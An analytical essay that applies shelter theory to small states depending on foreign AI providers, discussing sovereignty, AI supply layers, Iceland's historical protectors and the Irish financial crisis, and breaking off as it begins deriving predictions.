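# Shelter theory and small states that depend on foreign AI: what happens to sovereignty when a great power supplies the cloud, the models and the standards

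## What a small state imports when it imports AI

Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and Baldur Thorhallsson developed shelter theory, in the field of international relations, to explain how small states get by. They argue that a small state cannot meet all its own needs, so it takes political, economic and societal help from larger states and international organisations and gives up some freedom of action in return. They published the theory before today's AI systems existed. Governments have since begun to use AI to draft, translate, write software and defend networks, relying on systems that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, make and run.

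Most small states import AI as a service. A ministry sends its text abroad and gets an answer back, while the supplier keeps the system that produced it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The ban on foreigners lasted 18 days. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

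### Small states and middle powers

There is no agreed definition of a small state. Population is the usual measure, and *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017) reports cut-offs as high as 30 million people, though most academic definitions stop at 10 or 15 million. Other studies, which Thorhallsson lists elsewhere, set the cut-off at 1 million or 1.5 million. Iceland has about 400,000 people, Malta and Luxembourg between half a million and 700,000 each, Estonia just under 1.4 million and Singapore about six million. Estonia is therefore small under the 1.5 million cut-off but not the 1 million one, and Singapore is small only under cut-offs of 10 million or more. More than half of UN members have fewer than 10 million people.

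Population is also an incomplete measure of a state's size. Thorhallsson has proposed six kinds of size: fixed size (population and territory), sovereignty size (control of internal affairs and borders, and recognition by others), political size (armed forces, administration and domestic cohesion), economic size, perceptual size (how others see the state) and preference size (what its leaders want to do in the world). Singapore has very little territory but is large in several of these respects, while Iceland is small in most of them.

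Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, consider any numerical cutoff for small states arbitrary, since there is no reason why a country of 20 million should be a great power and one of 18 million a small state. They define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship that it cannot change on its own. For example, if the United States left NATO, the alliance would change fundamentally for every other member, whereas if Denmark left, Denmark would feel most of the consequences. By this definition, Romania is a small state in its relationship with Russia but a great power in its relationship with Moldova.

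Defining a small state as the weaker party in a relationship is easy to apply to AI, but perhaps covers too many states. Malta fits the definition, since American AI companies would barely be affected if its government cancelled all its contracts with them. But Germany and Japan are also the weaker party when they buy access to an American model, and they aren't generally considered small. For shelter theory, a small state must therefore be one whose population, economy, armed forces and administration are too small to meet some needs that larger states meet alone.

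Writers on AI call countries such as Germany and Japan middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the leading developers use. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses the term more loosely for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence the technology. The label has recently become a political programme too, which Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) traces to the January 2026 speech at Davos in which Canada's prime minister,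 Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite.

Middle powers differ from small states here mostly in bargaining power. South Korea makes memory chips that American AI companies need. The European Union can fine those companies or shut them out of a rich market. Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta share in the EU's power as members, but none of them could exercise it alone. Singapore is harder to classify because it has a small population but is ambitious enough that Chatham House consulted Singaporeans for its study of middle powers.

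### The layers of an AI service

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer adjusts these numbers by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, a process called training. Using the trained model to answer a question is called inference. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. Most frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the answers. Anybody may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

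Training and inference both need specialised chips, which no country makes alone. According to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), American firms such as Nvidia design the chips, Taiwan does the advanced fabrication, South Korea supplies memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build the chipmaking equipment. A small state usually has only the hardware it has bought.

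The chips sit in data centres, and cloud companies rent out access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest outside China. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. Small states vary more here than at the chip layer. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, reports that Singapore has over 70 data centres, more than 25 undersea cables and two national supercomputers. But much of the money behind its AI industry is foreign. Amazon's cloud arm alone is adding S$12 billion of investment by 2028. A small state may have the building, the electricity and the cable landing while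 a foreign company runs the machines.

Models come from even fewer places. Woodward and Rogoyski name Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as the leading general-purpose systems, all of them American, and estimate that keeping up with the best models costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is free to download but trails the best closed models. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of any one AI chip, so a ministry that wants to run the model itself must own or rent a cluster. Small states tend to have modest models for their own languages. Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages, began with about $52 million of public money, and its makers never meant it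 to rival frontier models.

Applications are the programs people use, such as a document assistant, a tax-office chatbot or a tool for spotting intruders on a network. Tanner and colleagues consider this the layer that most countries can realistically control, because local firms and agencies know the local law, language and records. Estonia, for instance, has built AI into its cyber defences. But an application that relies on a foreign model stops working if that model becomes unavailable.

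Someone must also decide whether an AI system is safe to use and how securely its users must handle it. The EU writes rules that its smaller members apply, and national institutes test models. The British and American institutes jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Singapore has its own safety institute and a testing framework, AI Verify. But most small administrations lack both the specialists and the access to check a frontier model themselves. Weak administration caused problems for small states before AI, too. Thorhallsson and Steinsson write that early in the Cold War, the United States refused to share intelligence with Iceland because Iceland could not store it securely enough.

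### One request, there and back

Suppose an official in Tallinn asks the assistant in her word processor to shorten a briefing paper. The application and the model are both American, and the model runs in an American company's data centre in Ireland. Several parties handle her request in the second or two before she sees an answer.

| Point on the route | Who controls it | Read? | Change? | Stop? |
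|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The ministry and the software company | Yes | Yes: the software adds its own instructions and any files it fetches | Yes, by closing the account |
| Networks and undersea cables | Telecoms operators and the states along the route | Only addresses, timing and volume, as long as the encryption holds | Not without breaking the encryption | Yes, by blocking or cutting the line |
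| Data centre | The cloud company, under Irish, EU and American law | Usually, since a model works on decrypted text | Yes, in principle | Yes, by customer or by country |
| Safety filters | The developer or the cloud company | Yes, mostly by machine | Yes, by passing the request to a weaker model | Yes, by refusing it |
| Model | The developer | Depends on who runs it | Yes: training shapes every answer, and a new version may answer differently | Yes, by withdrawing the model |
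| Answer and stored records | The cloud company, the developer and the software company | Yes, for as long as they keep records | Yes | Yes |

A foreign government can obtain data held on this equipment by giving orders to the company that operates it. Tanner and colleagues list such legal access from abroad among the reasons governments give for wanting AI of their own. A foreign government can also order a model's developer to stop supplying it, and a ministry can then lose the model even if it pays a cloud company to run it and the developer never sees the text. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that customers who used Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds also lost access in June 2026, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

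Encryption and a data centre on European soil make it harder for outsiders to read the briefing paper, but they do not protect the state against an order to withdraw the model.

If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the request never leaves the building and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski call this sovereignty at the level of inference and think it is within reach of states that could never train a frontier model. The ministry still inherits whatever the developer trained into the weights, and it still needs chips, which governments can also restrict. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of one Nvidia chip to China, though it later reversed the requirement. A chip restriction takes effect slowly, however, because machines already installed keep working.

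### Meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty has several meanings, and the official in Tallinn has not given up Estonia's sovereignty in all of them. Stephen Krasner's *Sovereignty* (1999) distinguishes four. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a legal equal that can sign treaties and join organisations. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace treaties of 1648, is freedom from outside authority within a state's own territory. Domestic sovereignty is the government's effective control of the country. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, including goods, money, people and information. Krasner argued that political leaders have mostly respected legal recognition but have treated the Westphalian rule much more loosely. Often the weaker state itself accepts outside authority, by treaty or by contract.

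Krasner's terms fit the case quite well, though he was not writing about AI. No state's legal recognition was at stake in June 2026. Interdependence sovereignty is strained whenever official text leaves the country for a machine that the state cannot inspect, and domestic sovereignty is at risk if a ministry cannot do its work when the model stops. Westphalian sovereignty is harder to apply, because the American order bound an American company and claimed no authority over any ministry abroad. A cloud contract that puts a ministry's files within reach of American law comes closer to outside authority, and the ministry will have signed that contract willingly.

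Definitions of "AI sovereignty" mix these senses, and some measure what a country owns. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, describes the full version as the Westphalian idea applied to technology, in which a state would produce all eight of the layers he counts at home, from data and energy to education and safety frameworks. He thinks this is impossible for most countries, and Tanner and colleagues say it is impossible for "almost any". Companies still have reasons to promote the idea. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) identifies Nvidia, which sells the chips, as one of the earliest and main promoters of "sovereign AI". According to a Stanford report that Chang (2026) summarises in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, the products sold as sovereign AI give governments more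 control over location and jurisdiction but none over the underlying technology.

The rival definitions are about choice. Song and colleagues define sovereignty as the ability to decide deliberately how a country uses AI, with real options among suppliers and something to fall back on if outside access fails. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds bargaining power and portability, meaning that a government can move its work from one supplier to another. Choice is the more realistic standard for a country the size of Estonia. It also suits the suppliers, who can go on selling. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings' donors, although Tanner and colleagues state that donations did not influence their report.

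Several writers try to join the two approaches. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree across data, computing power, models and norms. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it). A government can easily have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly objects that national inventories of models and data centres don't show whether a ministry can judge a system's performance without relying on the supplier's word.

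In June 2026, a ministry that had lost access to Anthropic's models could have switched to OpenAI or Google, if its software allowed it, because the order named only Anthropic. But all three companies are subject to the same government. A second American supplier therefore protects a small state against the failure of the first, but not against an order from Washington that covers both.

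## Shelter theory: its claims, its evidence and its critics

Long before AI, small states relied on a single foreign government for essential needs. Iceland, which has no army, left its defence to American forces for most of the period from 1941 to 2006, when the forces withdrew. Two years later Iceland's banks failed, and the US Federal Reserve refused to lend the country dollars. Shelter theory began as an explanation of why small Western states make the alliances they do, and Iceland is still its main example.

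### Balancing, bandwagoning and shelter

Scholars of international relations mostly agree that small states depend on larger ones, but they disagree about what small states need from them. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power, think first of military survival. *Do Small States Need 'Alliance Shelter'?* (Thorhallsson and Bailes, 2017) describes the two choices realists usually offer a small state. It can bandwagon, siding with the most powerful state nearby, or it can balance, joining a coalition against that state. Liberal scholars put more weight on access to large markets and on organisations whose rules restrain the powerful. Constructivists, who study how ideas and identities shape politics, add that small states want great powers to recognise them.

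Balancing and bandwagoning describe which side a state takes in a contest over security. Neither concept helps much with a country that faces no particular enemy but cannot train enough specialists at home, or one that needs a loan more than military protection. In *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'* (2016), Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson proposed the concept of shelter to cover such needs.

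Shelter theorists argue that small states differ from large ones politically, economically and socially, not only in military strength, and that domestic conditions therefore shape their alliances as much as foreign threats do. They also argue that small states gain more than large ones from international cooperation, especially from joining organisations. Besides small states' need for economic and societal help and what they give in return, shelter theorists emphasise the social and cultural ties through which much of that help arrives, which they think alliance theorists had neglected.

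Because the idea came from Western cases, they tried it on Armenia, Cuba and Singapore in a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test. They concluded that shelter explained the three countries' alliances better than traditional alliance theory did. Three cases picked by a theory's own inventors are weak support. Still, a former Soviet republic, a communist island and a rich Asian city-state have little in common with Iceland or with each other, so the theory could easily have failed to fit them.

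*The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) later extended the theory to small "entities" as well as small states, so that it also covers a self-governing territory's dealings with the state it belongs to. Thorhallsson edited two books that apply the theory to Iceland, and one of them, *Small states and shelter theory*, covers the country both before and after it became a state.

### Three kinds of shelter

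Political shelter is the kind of shelter closest to ordinary alliance theory. A small country cannot field a large army, and its small territory leaves little room to recover from a defeat. It also has few diplomats, so it may struggle to study a foreign-policy question, let alone bargain over it. Allies can supply troops and diplomatic backing. *A theory of shelter* (2018), a chapter of the same book, also counts administrative assistance as political shelter. International rules are another form of it. Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that organisations give a large state more to lose by cheating, which protects members that could never punish it themselves.

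Economic shelter makes up for a small home market. Small economies trade more and depend on fewer industries, so a change in world prices hits them harder. The help may be aid, investment, a cheap loan, access to a larger market or a shared currency. The theorists expect small states without it to suffer worse economic crises.

Societal shelter is the inflow of people and ideas. Thorhallsson and Steinsson claim that a small community stagnates in isolation because it cannot produce as many new ideas as a large one and is too small to teach everything at home. More than half of the Icelanders who have studied abroad did so in the other Nordic countries, and Iceland modelled its welfare system on theirs. Societal shelter is the theory's most distinctive part and also the hardest to measure, since nobody can say how much poorer Iceland would be without Danish universities.

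Shelter may make a crisis less likely, help a small state through one, or help it recover, but a protector that can do one of these may be unable to do another. In 1994 Iceland joined the European Economic Area (EEA), which opens the EU's single market to a few non-members. Thorhallsson writes in *Shelter Theory and Iceland* that the EEA brought growth and modernised the economy but also gave Iceland a sense of "false shelter". When Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, the EU turned down its request for help because it was not a member.

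The EEA may have made the crisis more likely. Its rules let Icelandic banks expand freely across Europe, and Iceland's government did not adopt the limits on capital flows that the agreement permitted and Norway used. An arrangement that counts as shelter in good years can therefore make a crisis worse.

### What shelter costs

David Vital, a writer on small states, observed in 1967 that a state which finds protection normally gives up some control of its resources and some freedom of political choice. Shelter theorists agree, noting that protectors attach conditions and may intrude in the small state's politics, economy or culture until its citizens regard the arrangement as a surrender of sovereignty. Thorhallsson and Steinsson add that a country's self-image can suffer when it has to align with a partner whose conduct it dislikes. Taking part in organisations also uses officials' time,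 which is scarce in a small administration.

Iceland faced several of these drawbacks at once when it joined the American and European sanctions that followed Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Russia, which had been buying about a tenth of Iceland's marine exports, retaliated in 2015. The Icelandic government considered withdrawing from the sanctions but stayed in. Thorhallsson (2018), in *A small state in world politics*, thinks it did so because Iceland depended on the United States and NATO for defence and on the EU for trade. A senior Russian official told him that Iceland "had to play the game of the United States".

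The government went on applying the sanctions but from October 2015 stopped signing the EU declarations that renewed them. Officials said the EU gave them too little time to respond, but Thorhallsson thinks the silence was deliberate and meant to keep relations with Moscow good. If he is right, a sheltered state keeps some room for manoeuvre, though in this case only over which statements it endorsed.

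EEA membership has a different drawback. Iceland has no seat in the institutions that write the single market's rules, and its authorities have to apply them even where they do not suit a country of its size. Many small states would think this a fair exchange for access to the market. Opponents of EU membership in Iceland have argued that joining and adopting the euro would leave the country unable to run its own economic policy.

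### Iceland's American protector

American shelter was generous while it lasted. The United States built and ran Iceland's international airport at Keflavík, and the American base accounted for between 2 and 5 per cent of Iceland's GDP. Iceland received more aid per head than any other country under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. American officials intervened at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank so that Iceland could bypass their loan criteria. American and NATO support also helped Iceland win all four Cod Wars, in which Britain disputed Iceland's right to extend its fishing limits.

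The main drawback was domestic division over the base, which remained a bitter issue until the late 1970s. But domestic politics had also been a reason for seeking protection. Thorhallsson writes that Iceland's ruling class feared Icelandic socialists as well as the Soviet Union. This fits the claim that domestic conditions shape a small state's alliances, and it could not be explained by a theory that considered only military threats.

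American generosity depended on Iceland's position in the North Atlantic, which mattered less after the Cold War. The United States closed the base in 2006 over fierce Icelandic objections. In 2008 Iceland asked the Federal Reserve for a currency swap, an arrangement in which one central bank lends its currency against another's. The Federal Reserve had offered swaps to Switzerland and the other Nordic countries but turned Iceland down. When Russia hinted that it might lend the money instead, the American ambassador in Reykjavík suggested that Washington reconsider. Officials there expressed relief that someone else might pay, but the Russian loan never came.

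The withdrawal was only partial. The 1951 defence agreement is still in force, and American and other NATO jets take turns patrolling Icelandic airspace. Iceland also made security arrangements with Britain, Denmark, Norway and Canada, drew up its first defence budget, applied to join the EU in 2009 and signed a free-trade agreement with China. Thorhallsson concludes that small states may get more reliable shelter from an organisation than from a single protector. Members share the risk and have agreed rules about helping one another, so it is harder for a large state to withdraw its protection.

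Iceland's later experience is awkward for the theory. In 2018 Thorhallsson judged that Iceland had still not replaced the shelter it had lost, yet its economy was by then among the fastest-growing in Europe. He also writes that Iceland was never under imminent military threat after 2006, and that it sought new protectors more because of how it saw itself than because of any outside danger. If a small state can do this well for a decade without a comparable protector, either shelter is less necessary than the theorists claim or Iceland's remaining ties were shelter enough. The theory does not specify how much shelter is enough, so it is hard to tell which.

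### The Nordic neighbours

Iceland's Nordic shelter gets less attention than the American base did, perhaps because it consists of many small arrangements. Together with the Nordic and Baltic states, Iceland has a say in running the IMF and the World Bank. Nordic officials have helped it negotiate with European organisations and handle the paperwork afterwards. Between 2009 and 2014, the three non-EU members of the EEA contributed €993 million in EEA Grants, of which Norway paid nearly 96 per cent and Iceland 3 per cent. Iceland's coastguard relies every day on Danish and NATO information about ships and aircraft in its area, and the country's computer emergency team works with its Nordic counterparts.

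After the crash, the common labour market allowed Icelanders to move to the other Nordic countries in large numbers, which relieved pressure on Iceland's job market and state budget. Iceland's population had been growing by more than 2.5 per cent a year but shrank by 0.5 per cent in 2009. Neighbouring economies provided shelter by absorbing people whom Iceland's could not employ, though such emigration harms a small society if the emigrants do not return.

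The other Nordic states have never been able to protect Iceland on their own, because they too rely on larger partners. Thorhallsson and Bailes note that the solidarity declaration the five Nordic countries adopted in 2011 expressly excludes military attack. During the 2008 financial crisis, the other Nordic states agreed to lend Iceland money but then held some of it back, for reasons that had more to do with Britain and the Netherlands than with Iceland.

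### Iceland and Ireland in the financial crisis

Thorhallsson and Steinsson compare Iceland with Ireland, which was in both the EU and the euro, and conclude that Ireland received help more quickly. This is the clearest evidence they offer that membership is beneficial.

Iceland's three largest banks failed within one week in October 2008. They made up 85 per cent of the banking system and had grown to nearly nine times the country's GDP. The next month, the IMF approved a loan worth 12.5 per cent of GDP, according to its *Ex Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access Under the 2008 Stand-By Arrangement* (2012). Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden promised another $2.5 billion. Poland promised $200 million, and the Faroe Islands, with some 48,000 inhabitants, promised $50 million.

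One of the failed banks had sold online savings accounts, called Icesave, to more than 400,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands. The British and Dutch governments repaid these savers and demanded the money from Iceland. The Nordic lenders tied their money to progress on the dispute, and the IMF could not complete its reviews until it was sure of that money, although a settlement was never a formal condition of the IMF loan. The first review came seven months late, partly for this reason and partly because Iceland's government had fallen. Thorhallsson says more bluntly that Britain and the Netherlands blocked the IMF's assistance and that the Nordic states joined in. Icelandic voters still rejected two repayment deals, in 2010 and 2011.

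Ireland had the support of the euro area's central banks. They had lent Irish banks about €140 billion by November 2010, a quarter of all lending by the European Central Bank (ECB), according to *Irish letters*, the ECB's own account of the episode. The Irish Times' *Tone of Trichet letter made it clear ECB was calling shots* reports that the ECB's president wrote to the Irish finance minister that month, warning that the ECB would authorise no more emergency funding unless Ireland applied for a bailout. Two days later the minister replied that he fully understood the ECB's concerns.

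| | Iceland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Position in 2008 | In the EEA, own currency | In the EU and the euro |
| Help from foreign or shared central banks | The Federal Reserve and the ECB refused | About €90 billion by January 2010 and €140 billion by November |
| Rescue programme | IMF, Nordic, Polish and Faroese loans from November 2008 | €85 billion from the EU and the IMF from late 2010 |
| Pressure from lenders | Nordic loans depended on progress over Icesave | Emergency lending depended on applying for a bailout |
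| Losses | Banks' creditors lost heavily; the state's net cost was about 20 per cent of GDP | The state had guaranteed bank debts of more than twice GDP |

So Ireland got help sooner than Iceland only in the form of central-bank money, since Iceland's formal rescue began two years before Ireland's. Ireland benefited from membership mainly through the scale of the lending, which was worth 85 per cent of GDP and which no IMF loan could have matched.

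It is less clear that Ireland fared better than Iceland. The economist Hilmarsson (2017), in *Small States Under Pressure*, calls Iceland's lack of economic shelter "a blessing", since loans to rescue its banks would have burdened the country for years. Iceland let the banks fail and the currency fall, and by 2016 it had growth above 7 per cent and unemployment of 3 per cent. He contrasts Iceland with the Baltic states, which sought shelter in the EU and accepted austerity and fixed exchange rates in return. The LSE blog article *Iceland alone and Latvia captured* (2018) reports that Latvia's public debt rose from 7 per cent of GDP in 2007 to 40 per cent in 2010. It also discusses Sweden's part in the crisis. Fixed exchange rates suited the Swedish banks that had lent heavily in the region. Sweden had learned from its own crisis in the 1990s to keep a floating currency, yet in 2012 its finance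 minister urged Latvia not to delay joining the euro.

A weakness in Hilmarsson's argument is that Iceland was not really alone. It had an exceptionally large IMF programme, Nordic loans, Nordic jobs for its unemployed and uninterrupted access to the EU market. It still lost about 10.5 per cent of its GDP over 2009 and 2010. Nor did European shelter cause all of Ireland's losses. Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick (2014), in *Iceland in Crisis D*, trace the Irish bailout to the bank guarantee, which the Irish government issued in September 2008 without consulting its European partners.

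But Hilmarsson is right that Iceland was freer to decide who bore its banks' losses than Ireland, which had more shelter and received more money. Iceland could make its banks' creditors bear much of the loss. When Ireland considered imposing losses on the senior bondholders of Anglo Irish Bank in late 2011, the ECB opposed it, although it estimated that this could save €3 billion to €4 billion. The ECB defends its position as the least damaging course for Ireland, and perhaps it was, but it was also protecting banks elsewhere in the euro area.

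### Sweden, Finland and a hypothetical Scotland

Thorhallsson and Steinsson also point out that Sweden and Finland joined the EU in 1995, shortly after severe economic crises. In their reading, the crises exposed the limits of what the two countries could do alone and led them to seek economic shelter.

The timing fits, but the Cold War had also just ended, and both countries had stayed neutral throughout it. Thorhallsson and Bailes themselves give more varied motives. Finland had lost its Soviet trade and wanted to settle its place in the West, and it joined every EU policy, including the euro. Sweden wanted the market for its industrial exports, and its voters rejected the euro in 2003. Norway negotiated entry at the same time, but its voters rejected membership, as they had before. Thorhallsson and Bailes connect this to oil, gas and fish, which made the EU's protection seem worth less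 than the sovereignty Norway would give up. This is plausible, but it means that the theory alone predicts only that these countries would want shelter, while their choice of shelter depends on their exports, geography and politics.

The economic shelter that Finland and Sweden gained from EU membership did not replace military shelter. The EU's treaties commit members to help one another if attacked, but Thorhallsson and Bailes expected this commitment to have little practical effect. Wieslander finds that by 2016 both countries had worked so closely with NATO that they were informal allies. Finland joined the alliance in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

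The chapter on Scotland applies the theory to a hypothetical case. Scots voted against independence in 2014, but Thorhallsson and Bailes ask where a separate Scotland, with about five million people, would have sought shelter. They name NATO, the EU, the United States and the rest of the United Kingdom, which would still have been the main protector. The Scottish National Party wanted to keep the pound, which implied backing from the Bank of England, and it suggested sharing air and naval bases. Scotland would have depended on London for its currency and much of its security even after legal independence.

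The paper predicted that independence would change what Scotland had to give in return for shelter, but not necessarily reduce it. Scotland would probably have had to send troops on NATO missions. It would have had fewer votes in the EU than the United Kingdom had, though it could have cast them in its own interests. The governing party also wanted to remove British nuclear submarines from their base at Faslane while staying in a nuclear alliance. In the paper's view, NATO could have accepted this, since Norway and Denmark had joined while refusing to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. The paper stated firmly that the Nordic states, which Scottish nationalists admired, could offer support and a model but could not replace any of the four.

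The chapter is weak evidence for the theory because it describes events that never happened. It is more useful as a demonstration of the method, which is to list what a state cannot do alone, identify who could do it, and assess what each provider would want in return. Such a list can quickly go out of date. The chapter treated continued EU membership as the obvious solution for trade, but Britain left the EU in 2020, taking Scotland with it.

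### A definition that guarantees success

Thorhallsson defines shelter as a relationship that is favourable to the small state, and he and Steinsson write that the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks for a relationship to count as shelter. They also claim that small states need shelter to prosper. Together, these claims make the theory hard to disprove, because a relationship with a protector counts as shelter when the small state does well out of it and as something else when it does badly.

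Small states have often been dominated by powers that took more than they gave, and it would be odd to call that shelter. But excluding such relationships from the definition makes it true by definition that shelter benefits small states, so this cannot count as a finding. A fair test would first identify an arrangement, such as a base agreement, a currency union or a supply contract, without regard to how it turned out, and then weigh what the small state gained against what it gave up. It would also compare the arrangement with the state's alternatives. The Irish and Icelandic cases come closest to such a test, and they do not clearly support the theory.

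Some of the theorists' other claims could be proved false, which makes them more valuable. Organisations might be no more reliable than single protectors. In Iceland's case, NATO kept up its patrols, but two governments with a grievance were able to slow down the IMF. Small states might not gain more from membership than large ones, and they might stay in relationships that have turned against them. Thorhallsson and Steinsson say that small units have often left or changed such relationships, but a state can leave only if it has an alternative.

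Whether shelter benefits a small state also depends on whose benefits one counts. The American base enriched Iceland as a whole, but Icelanders disagreed about whether they wanted it. Russian counter-sanctions hurt fishing companies, while the alliance that made Iceland accept them protected everyone. A government may reasonably decide that the benefits outweigh the harms, but the theory has no rule for weighing a lost export market against greater security.

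Baldacchino (2018), in *Book review*, remarks that Thorhallsson is an Icelander and never misses a chance to illustrate his argument from Iceland's history. The book defends Iceland as an ideal case because it is tiny beside its neighbours and was isolated for so long that one can trace the effect of each outside contact. This makes Iceland useful for working out how shelter operates, but gives little reason to assume that other small states resemble it. Few of them have had no army, a location that a superpower badly wanted, and four wealthy neighbours with similar institutions.

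Other scholars doubt that size explains as much as shelter theorists suppose. Gvalia and colleagues (2013) studied Georgia, which turned against its powerful neighbour Russia when theories of small states would have predicted accommodation. They attribute this to Georgian leaders' beliefs about their country's identity and purpose. Gigleux (2016) objects that small states do not all behave alike, and that a state's policy may change sharply while its size stays the same. Shelter theorists can reasonably reply that they explain why small states need help and leave the choice of helper to politics, but this concedes much of the critics' point.

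### Abandonment and entrapment

Wivel and Ingebritsen, in *Why shelter theory matters*, regard shelter as a general theory of how small states behave, more fine-grained than the theory of balancing. Pedersen (2023), in *Small states shelter diplomacy*, calls the theory promising but underdeveloped. He finds it unclear how seeking shelter works in practice, how it differs from living off a great power's strength, and whether it still helps when the small state and its protector want different things.

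He combines shelter theory with the alliance dilemma, an older idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1980s. An ally may fail to help when needed (abandonment), or it may draw its partner into policies and conflicts that the partner would rather avoid (entrapment). Guarding against one tends to increase the risk of the other. A small state that proves its loyalty at every opportunity gives its protector a reason to stay, but it ends up committed to whatever the protector does. If it keeps its distance, it has more freedom, but its protector can abandon it more easily.

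Hiding and bandwagoning are the extreme responses. A state that hides opts out of parts of an alliance or organisation and accepts that its partners may do less for it. A state that bandwagons adapts to the strongest member and accepts the entanglement. Pedersen places shelter between the two. The small state uses a stronger partner's power for its own ends while keeping a fairly high degree of control, and it can combine much larger protectors with partners nearer its own size.

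He applies this to Denmark's European policy. Denmark hid in 1993, when it secured exemptions from the single currency, EU defence policy, European citizenship, and justice and home affairs. It also had a protector inside the organisation. In a review published by the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS, 2019), Pedersen writes that Britain, which had joined at the same time, helped Denmark balance the two risks. Denmark could hold its reservations more safely because a large member had similar ones. It lost that protection when Britain left the EU for reasons unrelated to Denmark, so a small state can be abandoned without anyone making a decision about it.

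The same review contains a study of Denmark's military missions which suggests that entrapment can be hard to see. Danish politicians were mostly willing to meet American expectations, typically before the Americans had made concrete requests, so Washington didn't have to threaten them. An observer looking only for open pressure would have concluded that Denmark was acting freely. Perhaps it was, but fear of abandonment would produce the same behaviour.

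Pedersen's version is easier to test than the original. Abandonment and entrapment are events that researchers can look for without first deciding whether the relationship was worth having. The United States partly abandoned Iceland in 2006 and again in 2008. The Russian sanctions look more like entrapment, at least for the fishing industry. Pedersen still does not say how much of either a small state should tolerate.

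### Small states' own influence

Long's *Small States, Great Power?* starts from what small states can achieve, whereas shelter theory can make them sound passive, as if they only find a protector and accept its terms. Long distinguishes intrinsic power, which comes from a state's own assets; derivative power, which it gains by getting a great power to act on its behalf; and collective power, which it exercises together with others. The title of his later book, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022), reflects the same emphasis.

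Long's approach and shelter theory overlap more than this suggests. Thorhallsson and Steinsson argued in 2017 that small states can influence world politics. According to DIIS (2020), later studies have modified shelter theory by showing how small states relied on diplomacy, knowledge and leadership on the UN Security Council and took part in setting the agenda for action against piracy in the Indian Ocean. The main difference is that shelter theorists look first at what a small state lacks and who can supply it, while Long looks first at what it has that others want.

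The Cod Wars are a good case for both shelter theory and its critics. Iceland took on Britain, a far stronger country, four times and won. It had an asset of its own, its position in the North Atlantic, and used it to obtain American support, which was also its shelter. But this kind of influence lasts only as long as the stronger state has a reason to provide support. By 2006 the Soviet Union was gone, and Iceland could no longer use the threat of Russia to keep the Americans close. The American base closed that year, although Iceland argued against the closure until the end.

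## What the theory predicts for states that import AI

Shelter theorists wrote about troops, loans and universities but did not discuss frontier models, so the five predictions below are inferences from their premises. If a prediction fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory. The theorists' definition of shelter also makes any outcome easy to explain afterwards, so it helps to state beforehand what would count against each prediction.

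### Importing AI along with other help

Shelter theory assumes that small states have political, economic and societal needs they cannot meet alone. A small state has too few specialists to train a frontier model and too small a home market to pay for one, so the theory predicts that it will import the technology. Thorhallsson and Steinsson also cite economic studies finding that small neighbours benefit most from innovation in large states.

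So far this is a weak prediction, since large states like Germany and Japan import frontier models too. The theory's more distinctive claim is that small states need all three kinds of help together. A government that adopts a foreign model also has to protect it from intruders, find data centres to run it and teach people to use it, preferably in their own language. A large importer can do much of this itself. The theory predicts that a small one will look abroad for all of it at about the same time, though not necessarily to one provider, and Thorhallsson and Bailes thought an independent Scotland would need four providers.

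The prediction would fail if a small state trained a competitive frontier model with its own money and people. It would also fail if small states bought AI as they buy office software, without seeking help with security or skills. If larger states such as Germany and Japan sought the same help just as eagerly, smallness would not explain the dependence on foreign AI.

### Accepting conditions and leaving

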